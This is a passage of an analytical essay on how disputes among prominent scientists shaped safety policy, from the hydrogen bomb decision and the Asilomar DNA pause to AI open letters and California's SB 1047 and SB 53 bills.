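The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The decision went first to the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the committee.

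All eight members present at the General Advisory Committee's October 1949 meeting opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought such an effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Six, including Oppenheimer, said the United States should never build the bomb, because it might become an instrument of genocide. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil "in any light" but tied American restraint to a pledge by other countries. The committee's advice therefore rested mostly on moral and strategic judgement, where physicists had no special authority.

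The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. Teller and his allies lobbied Congress, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the weapon, and Truman referred the question to a committee of three senior officials. In a meeting of about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, Truman asked them whether the Soviet Union could build one. They said yes, and he ordered the work to go ahead.

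Historians generally attribute Truman's decision more to the Soviet test, the military's support and the political danger of appearing to let the Soviet Union get ahead than to Teller out-arguing Oppenheimer. The political scientist Warner Schilling argued in 1961 that Truman chose the course that seemed to close off the fewest options. It is hard to imagine a president in 1950 deciding otherwise, even if scientists had been united in opposition, so they might still have lost. The experts' positions also changed. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised a workable design, and Oppenheimer, who found it "technically sweet", dropped his opposition to developing it.

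The personal conflict had a clearer effect in 1954, when the commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. His resistance to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges. The commission's chairman was now Lewis Strauss, who had supported the bomb as a commissioner and resented Oppenheimer. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

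The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his security clearance. The commission agreed by four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The US energy secretary voided the decision in 2022, citing a flawed process.

The hearing came too late to affect Truman's 1950 decision, but it removed the most famous sceptic from the government's advisers. In this case, as in Lindemann's removal from the radar committee and Tizard's loss of influence in 1940, the winners mainly gained control over who would advise on the next question.

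### The recombinant DNA pause

People who want a pause on AI, as the signatories of the 2023 open letter did, often cite a precedent from biology. In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape and infect people.

The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, who had postponed such an experiment of his own, led a group of eleven scientists who published a letter in *Science* in July 1974. They asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work:

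- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed a central part of the technique and had much to lose from a delay.

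Researchers generally observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace it. They were divided. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed restrictions, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that guidelines would harden into law. The organisers got agreement partly because Sydney Brenner promoted the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, which made it possible to match precautions to risk. It also helped that lawyers then warned the scientists they could be liable for accidents.

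Nearly everyone accepted a final statement that let most work resume under safeguards and deferred the most dangerous experiments. The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 with four levels of physical containment. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants, although they were not law. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them and partly because new evidence made the hazards look smaller. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines within three years of issuing them.

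The usual explanation for the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA is that responsible scientists put safety ahead of their careers, which is partly true. The historian Susan Wright emphasises that the organisers narrowed the question to laboratory accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, so that participants could settle it as a technical problem. By acting early, scientists also kept much of the rule-making among themselves. This was what Gieryn called boundary-work, done here to protect scientists' autonomy, but their fear of accidents may still have been sincere.

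### The genome-editing moratorium

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Any children they have could inherit the changes. The following March, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on using heritable editing to produce children. Laboratory research on embryos could continue. They suggested that governments pledge not to permit heritable editing to produce children for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could allow particular uses if it gave public notice, consulted internationally and found broad support at home.

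Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of the editing tool CRISPR, signed the call for a moratorium, as did Paul Berg. The NIH's director endorsed it. Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, declined to sign, saying that she preferred strict regulation to an indefinite moratorium with no path to responsible use. David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's 1974 letter, also declined, because he thought the word "moratorium" implied rigid rules. The American and British science academies set up an international commission instead.

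The split did not fully match the sides in the bitter patent dispute over CRISPR. Doudna's university was fighting the Broad Institute, where Zhang worked and which Eric Lander, the first-named author of the call, directed. But Charpentier was on Doudna's side in the dispute and still signed the call. Doudna, Baltimore and Berg had jointly urged scientists in 2015 to hold back from clinical use, so they disagreed less about the danger than about how to prevent it.

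No global moratorium followed. In 2019 the World Health Organization's director-general urged regulators not to allow further clinical work until its implications had been properly considered, and in 2020 the academies' commission concluded that the technology was not ready. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. The organisers of a 2023 international summit still called heritable editing unacceptable at that time.

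The proposal for an international pledge was endorsed but went no further, though the restraint it called for was already widespread. In 2020, Françoise Baylis, one of the signatories, and her colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing and none that explicitly permitted it. Many of those bans were older than the call, so they can't have resulted from it.

### Why one pause took hold

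Both calls came from eminent scientists, and Berg signed both, so fame alone doesn't explain why only the first produced a coordinated halt.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Heritable editing, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Unity | Inventors of the technique signed, and the fiercest arguments came after the pause began | Leading figures declined at once, and major academies chose another route |
| Cost of stopping | Months of delay to promising experiments | Low for most researchers, since few were ready to try it in patients |
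| Who had to stop | A fairly small group of specialised laboratories | Potentially any fertility clinic with the right skills, in any country |
| Control over funding | The NIH paid for much of the American work | US law barred federal money for embryo research, and clinics could charge patients |

The scientists at Asilomar in 1975 produced rules even though they were divided, as scientists were over heritable genome editing in 2019. At Asilomar they argued in one place, with a deadline, and the NIH was ready to turn whatever they agreed on into conditions for grants. The 2019 split was very public, and it may have given governments a reason to wait for the academies' commission.

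How much signatories had to give up explains less here. Those who signed the 1974 pause gave up experiments they wanted to do, while most of the 2019 signatories gave up nothing, yet the second call did no better. The first pause was at least temporary, and researchers could expect permission to continue afterwards. The 2019 call offered no comparable bargain to a clinic that hoped to sell the procedure.

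Control over funding probably mattered most. In 1976 the NIH could threaten to withdraw a laboratory's funding. In 2019 its director openly supported the proposed moratorium on heritable gene editing, but the agency had no grants for this work to withdraw. Private money has since made this lack of leverage harder to fix. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, announced about $30 million for research on heritable editing. The moratorium also needed many governments to agree, while the 1976 guidelines needed only one funder's decision.

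Two cases can't rank these explanations conclusively, because several conditions differed between them. A useful third case would be a call for a pause that divided famous scientists in a field with a single dominant funder. If the pause happened anyway, unity among scientists would look less important.

### The trouble with learning from famous quarrels

These cases show that an adviser's friendship with a leader can protect a policy, that a security hearing can remove a critic from government, and that a funder can turn a voluntary pause into working rules. They provide almost no evidence of how often these things happen, because all four were chosen for being famous.

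The way historians select cases can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose that 100 of 200 safety proposals set off a quarrel between famous scientists, and that half the proposals fail whether or not there is a quarrel. Historians like a story in which a feud defeats a good idea, so they write books about 25 of the 50 disputed proposals that failed but only 5 of the 50 that succeeded. Someone who reads all 30 books will find that 83 percent of the disputed proposals failed and may conclude that quarrels make proposals fail, even though they have no effect in this example.

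The surviving records add a similar bias. Snow had only one side's diaries. The 1954 hearing produced a published transcript of nearly a thousand pages, in which physicists gave their opinions of one another at length, while the meeting at which Truman settled the hydrogen bomb decision took seven minutes. A historian who relies on the most detailed records will spend longer on the feud.

To tell whether a feud made any difference, researchers need to choose cases by proposal instead of by quarrel. They can list the measures proposed in some period, including those that nobody famous opposed, and then find out which were adopted. The obscure cases are tedious to research, but they are needed for comparison.

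## Open letters on AI and what came of their demands

Open letters suit this way of choosing cases because signatories commit to a dated text, so anyone can check later whether they got what they asked for. Four such texts have been central to the public argument about AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised a letter on research priorities in January 2015, a letter asking for a six-month pause in March 2023, and a statement against building superintelligence in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023.

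### How often open letters get results

Volunteers maintain an online list of open letters by academics and note whether the signatories got what they wanted. The list covers 32 letters from 1990 to 2023, on subjects such as climate policy, nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine.

| Was the demand met? | Letters |
|---|---|
| Yes | 1 |
| No | 10 |
| Not applicable | 8 |
| Left blank | 12 |
| Unclear entry | 1 |

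Only 11 letters have a clear outcome, and one of them succeeded, a rate of 9 percent. Another 12 have no recorded outcome. If all of those failed, the rate would be 4 percent, and if they all succeeded, it would be 57 percent.

At least one blank in the yes-or-no column should be a yes. In 2021, more than 1,500 scientists and other experts asked President Biden to commit to cutting American emissions at least 50 percent from their 2005 level by 2030, and that April he announced a target of 50 to 52 percent. Another blank is for a letter from 296 academics asking the World Trade Organization to ban harmful fishing subsidies. WTO members agreed in 2022 to ban some of them, so neither yes nor no fits.

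The list also leaves out letters that drew few signatures or little press coverage, so it can't show how often obscure letters succeed. And a met demand doesn't prove that the letter worked. In the one recorded success, 83 internet engineers asked Congress in 2011 to stop two anti-piracy bills. Congress shelved the bills in January 2012, after thousands of websites shut down for a day in protest and large technology companies lobbied against them. Congress would probably have shelved them without the engineers' letter.

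If Biden's target counts as a success, the success rate is 2 out of 12, or 17 percent. A defensible starting guess for a letter with a specific demand is a 5 to 20 percent chance of success, or lower if the people who would have to comply stand to lose money. The volunteers marked the 2015 AI letter "not applicable" and left the pause letter blank.

### The 2015 letter on research priorities

The 2015 letter came out of a private conference that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They attached a document with examples of suitable projects.

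More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total eventually passed 11,000. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Musk, Stephen Hawking, the three founders of DeepMind, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who thought the press was giving AI's dangers too much attention. People had little reason to refuse because signing didn't require them to stop doing anything or agree about how large the danger was.

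The research proposed in the letter was funded, at least on a small scale. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for it within days of the letter's release, and in July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Musk was already one of FLI's advisers, though, so the letter may have publicised a programme that would have gone ahead anyway.

### The March 2023 pause letter

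By 2023 the Future of Life Institute was demanding much more. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that this point had come.

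They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated material, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

Bengio, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Stuart Russell signed the letter. The institute counts 31,810 signatures, although other reports put the number above 50,000 within two months. Signature checks may explain the difference. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that early signatures in the names of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were fake, and that the institute then began verifying new ones.

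People refused for very different reasons:

- Altman said the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause".
- Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything.
- Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and entrepreneur, argued that only governments could enforce a pause and that having them do so would be "awful innovation policy", as Fortune (2023) reported.
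- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, thought six months far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.
- Hinton still worked at Google, and later explained that he hadn't wanted to criticise AI companies publicly before leaving.

Spinellis objected in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that setting the limit exactly at OpenAI's best model would give OpenAI's competitors six months to catch up. Musk's new AI company made this suspicion look more reasonable. The limit was also hard to apply. FLI suggested measuring a model's power by the computation used in training, but OpenAI had not disclosed that figure for GPT-4, so another lab couldn't have known whether its own model exceeded the limit.

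The proposed pause was endorsed but never adopted, and no frontier lab announced one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't "for some time", but he presented this as the company's existing plan. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4.

That September, Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads FLI, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected the letter to stop the companies, which he said were in a "race to the bottom". By then the institute had moved on to more specific requests, such as registration of large computing resources and licences for deploying powerful systems.

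### What the signatories wanted

Others shared Tegmark's low expectations. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory at MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories, and the rest could fill in a form.

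"Almost none" of the signatories had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and nobody the students spoke to was confident that it would happen. Many liked the idea. One called it "a particularly wise decision", and another thought no model stronger than GPT-4 was safe to develop. Several others thought it was the wrong request. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory admitted not having read the whole letter.

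Most signatories wanted attention from the public or regulators, and some also hoped to give developers an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the labs had probably slowed down a little as a result, but conceded that nobody could know. Only a few signatories were mainly worried about extinction. The others talked more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of large companies.

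The students describe their sample as very small and biased, and it includes only people who signed. Most of the interviews took place in April and May, when the labs were plainly continuing their work and signatories could easily say they had never expected a pause. Tegmark's remark in September has the same weakness. Even so, Vardi had no obvious reason to invent a disagreement with a letter he had signed.

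These answers make the signature count a poor measure of support for a pause. Suppose that 80 percent of the researchers who favoured a pause would sign if asked, and so would 40 percent of those who opposed it but wanted attention for AI's risks. A signature would then only double the odds that the signer favoured a pause. A government would have been about right to treat the 30,000 signatures as a sign of broad unease, but not as votes for a moratorium.

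### The charge that the letters distract

The letter's organisers cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, in support of their opening claim about "human-competitive intelligence". "Stochastic parrots" are programs that string likely words together without understanding them. The paper's four authors were furious. One of them, Gebru, wrote, "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper."

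Gebru and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied on 31 March. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that the harms are already here and come from the people and companies who deploy AI, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

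Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities served FLI's supporters, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Goldman (2023) reported in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement against AI* that more than 150 academics, researchers and policy specialists, including two former White House advisers, signed a competing statement on AI harms in June.

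Parts of this criticism have decent answers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) pointed out in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it had not asked anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued that societies can manage several risks at once. Interviews with signatories also support the defence, since most of those interviewed shared much the same worries as the critics.

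Researchers have since run experiments to test whether extinction warnings make the public care less about present harms. But a legislative committee that spends a year on catastrophic risk has less time for biased hiring software, whatever the public thinks, and Hendrycks did not address this in his answer.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in an academic review that speculation about existential risk from AI gets in the way of regulating present harms. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. The review is better evidence about the papers than about regulation, because finding weak papers doesn't show what legislators would otherwise have done. It also excluded work that hadn't been peer reviewed.

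They are less convincing on who benefits. They list the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among the people whose political ties helped make existential risk central to American policy, but he has publicly ridiculed such fears and opposed rules based on them.

Critics accuse the letters of serving AI companies in several ways, but not every accusation fits every text. OpenAI would have lost its lead in a pause, so Altman had little to gain from the March letter except the impression that GPT-4 was frighteningly powerful. Competitors had more to gain. The suspicion that lab executives were advertising their products, or hoping for rules that would keep smaller companies out, fits the May statement better, because they signed it.

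### The May 2023 statement on extinction

The statement was a single sentence that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researcher David Krueger had suggested one sentence instead of a letter so that more people could agree to it.

Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people, including Altman, Hassabis and Hinton, had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk by the day of its release. Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed, but LeCun didn't. Gebru objected that some of the people raising the alarm had put billions of dollars into the companies building AI.

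The statement reached the endorsed step and could hardly have gone further, since the signatories hadn't said what anyone should do. Signing required little of them, and an executive could sign sincerely and still carry on training models. The statement did give politicians a sentence to quote, and two heads of government or their equivalents soon quoted it.

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk in her annual address to the European Parliament. She also called for a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, ANSA (2023) reported. Six weeks later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed an international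 panel of experts to report on the science of AI.

Sunak also gave a reason for listening, saying that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks. This is nearly conclusive evidence that prominent signatories influenced him, unless he had already made up his mind. The dates help to check whether he had.

### Separating the letters from ChatGPT

ChatGPT made AI a political subject and also prompted the open letters, so a government that acted in late 2023 might have been responding to either. The British record is detailed enough to check which of them the government there was responding to.

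| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 13 March 2023 | The British government announces a taskforce on the large models behind such products |
| 22 March | Date of the pause letter |
| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 24 May | Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and they discuss "existential threats" |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
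| 7 June | Sunak announces an international AI safety summit |
| 18 June | The government appoints Ian Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, to chair the taskforce |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the statement and announces that Britain will set up the institute |

The taskforce came before both texts, so neither can have caused it, though ChatGPT could have. Three of the people who would sign the statement also spoke to Sunak about extinction six days before it came out. As with Lindemann and Churchill, private access to the prime minister may have mattered more than the public argument.

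The taskforce's purpose did change, however. In March the government mainly wanted Britain to have its own capability in large AI models, but by October it was turning the taskforce into an institute that would examine dangers up to loss of control. ChatGPT's popularity alone doesn't explain this change very well, because it was as good a reason to invest in AI as to fear it. The letters, the May meeting and Hogarth's appointment all fit a shift towards safety, but the record doesn't show how much each contributed. Hogarth had also written a widely read newspaper essay in April urging AI companies to slow down, so his signature on the letter was probably not what got him the job.

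None of this led to binding rules. In the speech that quoted the extinction statement, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and told people not to lose sleep over the risk. Critics still thought the government's approach gave too much weight to speculative catastrophes, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. The expert panel did go ahead, and governments at the November summit commissioned an international report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio.

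In a newsletter marking the pause letter's first anniversary, the Future of Life Institute (2024) celebrated a year of "unprecedented momentum" and welcomed the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. The letter might have strengthened some of the act's clauses, but it didn't start the process. The European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, and the version that member governments agreed in December 2022 already covered general-purpose AI.

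Bareis and colleagues note that Bengio later chaired one of the groups drafting the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. Hogarth and Bengio both got roles in AI policy after signing a letter whose main demand was not met, though Bengio's scientific standing would probably have earned him a place without the letter.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 FLI again made a specific demand. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be done "safely and controllably". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

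This was a much broader coalition. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak signed alongside Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also signed. The number of signatures has since passed 134,000. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one. Altman would have been asking for a ban on superintelligence, which OpenAI openly aims to build.

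Russell, who supported the demand for a "prohibition", said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it as a ban, which is the more natural reading of the word.

Under the consensus condition, public disagreement among experts would keep the prohibition in place rather than give officials an excuse to let development continue. If LeCun declared a system safe and Hinton did not, there would be no consensus unless an official ruled that one of them wasn't a relevant expert.

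FLI published a poll at the same time, in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark claimed that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". But the poll had found that 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation, and the other 95 percent presumably included people with no firm opinion.

By December 2026, no government had enacted the prohibition the statement called for, although lab leaders had begun to propose ways of slowing development that autumn. The statement has more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter, but it has not moved beyond endorsement.

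### Do narrow, funded requests do better?

Of the four letters, only the 2015 letter's main request was carried out. Researchers wanted money, a donor close to the organisers could provide it, and no company had to give anything up. But comparing the letters can't show how much these advantages mattered, because other things also changed between 2015 and 2025.

The pause letter allows a better comparison. The same people made several demands on the same day, so their fame can't explain any difference in how far those demands got.

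| Demand in the March 2023 letter | Cost to the labs | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | Very high | Endorsed |
| Public money for safety research | None | Carried out in Britain |
| Watermarks on AI output | Low | Promised by seven American companies in July 2023, then made law in the EU |
| Tracking of very large training runs | Low | Required by a US executive order in October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025 |
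| Liability for harm | Possibly high | Partly made law: the EU extended product liability to software in 2024 but dropped a separate AI liability bill in 2025 |

The less demanding measures got further, with liability as a partial exception. Most of them also predated the letter, which may not have improved their chances. Gebru and her co-authors had proposed watermarking two years earlier, and the European liability bills dated from 2022.

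Making a demand narrow was not enough to get it met. The pause would have applied to only a handful of companies, for a fixed period, and to one kind of training, but it would have required those companies to give up a lot. The lab leaders' signatures follow the same pattern. DeepMind's founders signed the 2015 letter, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the one-sentence statement, which committed them to nothing, but none of them signed the two texts that would have restricted their companies.

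A later letter from employees of frontier labs asked only for preparations that would make it possible to slow development in future. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, credits its wide support partly to this limited demand, because people could sign without believing that it was already time to slow down. This is a sensible way to collect signatures, and preparing is easier for companies than pausing. But it postpones the decision to slow down, and the companies will still have the same reasons to refuse.

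Modest requests also have limited effects, even when they are granted. The 2015 signatories got their research programme, but in 2023 Musk, Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Tallinn, who had all signed that letter, signed another to complain that the labs were in an "out-of-control race".

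## Rival experts and AI safety legislation in the United States

Hinton, Bengio and Russell went beyond open letters in 2024 by backing California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have made frontier labs legally responsible for testing their models. Other famous computer scientists opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator. Comparing the two texts shows which provisions remained after the dispute.

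### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, which few if any existing models did. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan, publish an edited copy and follow it
- test each model, and hold it back if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack
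- keep the ability to shut down every copy under their control
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could also have held developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

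Wiener softened the bill in August, partly at Anthropic's request. He replaced a planned regulatory division with a smaller board, removed criminal penalties for lying to regulators, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed the softened one by about three to one. Legislators did not wait for scientists to agree, so if the scientists' dispute stopped the bill, it did so by influencing Newsom.

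### The experts take sides

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, came out against the bill on 6 August. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that developers can't predict every use of their models and shouldn't be liable for other people's misuse. She also thought the shutdown rule would scare programmers away from open models, which anyone can download and modify, and that universities and small companies would suffer most.

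The next day Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it would not require companies to get a licence. Bengio (2024) then answered Li in an op-ed of his own. He agreed with her that federal rules would be better, but thought state action was indispensable because Congress was gridlocked.

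Part of this dispute was about what the bill said. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, wrote in an open letter to Li that her description didn't match his understanding of the bill. He had a good case on the shutdown rule. Wiener had already limited the main requirements to models "controlled by the developer" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), so nobody would have had to switch off a copy that someone else had downloaded. Li's worry about liability was more reasonable, because a company can't recall an open model after releasing it, and a cautious lawyer might have advised against releasing one.

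Andrew Ng told Fortune (2024) that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but SB 1047 was not. He and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. LeCun had long disagreed with Hinton and Bengio about the size of the danger, but most of the argument about SB 1047 concerned liability, open models and which level of government should act.

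The companies were also divided over the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks such as biological weapons. After the August changes, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk called it a tough decision but said California should probably pass the bill, even though it would have covered his own AI company. In September, employees of several AI companies signed a letter of support, as did Hinton and a former leader of OpenAI's safety research (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024).

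Several of the experts had money at stake. Li had founded World Labs, a start-up that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The company was unlikely to train a model expensive enough for SB 1047 to cover, but one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, was campaigning against the bill. On the other side, a sister organisation of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety was sponsoring the bill. Hendrycks gave up his stake in an AI safety start-up after critics said the bill could bring the company customers.

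### Reasons or reputations

Politicians and lobbyists usually introduced their chosen experts by their standing in the field. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". The California Chamber of Commerce's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* listed Li's titles before her arguments. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener's office called the experts on its side, Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers of all time.

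Eight Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill on 15 August, arguing that methods for measuring catastrophic risk were still immature and that the bill would hurt California's technology economy. After the amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote again that there were "still substantial problems with the underlying construct". They had evidently read the bill and weren't simply deferring to Li. But the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, found that the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement both cited Li's op-ed prominently and that neither mentioned her company. The opponents cited Li despite her error about the shutdown rule, which suggests that they valued her name more than the details of her argument.

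Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) doesn't name any scientist, but readers can match his reasons with the objections that opponents had made in public.

| Objection | Who pressed it | In the veto message |
|---|---|---|
| Rules should depend on how people use AI, not on the size of the model | Ng and LeCun | Central |
| The science of catastrophic risk is immature | Democrats in Congress | Repeated, as a demand for "empirical evidence and science" |
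| Open models and university research would suffer | Li | Absent, apart from a general remark about innovation |
| National security risks belong to the federal government | OpenAI | Rejected |

Newsom's message does not include Li's main argument, although he had told a technology conference twelve days earlier that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. His argument is closest to Ng and LeCun's, but he could have found it in many other places, including the European Union's AI Act, which sorts many AI systems by their use.

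As one of his reasons for the veto, Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous", a passage The Hill quoted. This reason fits badly with the opposition's case, because the obvious remedy would be a bill that covered more models, which the companies lobbying for a veto certainly didn't want.

### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help lead a group of experts to advise California on AI safeguards. She wrote the group's report with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, according to the website California Compute. None of the bill's three most famous scientific supporters got a comparable role. Lindemann's and Teller's allies had also gained more say over who would advise on the next decision.

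The final version, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. It took the possibility of severe and irreversible harm seriously, and recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and accept outside evaluation. Three weeks later Wiener, crediting the report, added requirements for safety plans and incident reports to SB 53, which until then had mainly covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

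| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow | Write, publish and follow |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No equivalent rule |
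| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, 30 percent for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and some contractors | Mainly employees who work on safety risks |
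| Checks on customers renting very large amounts of computing power | Required | None |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

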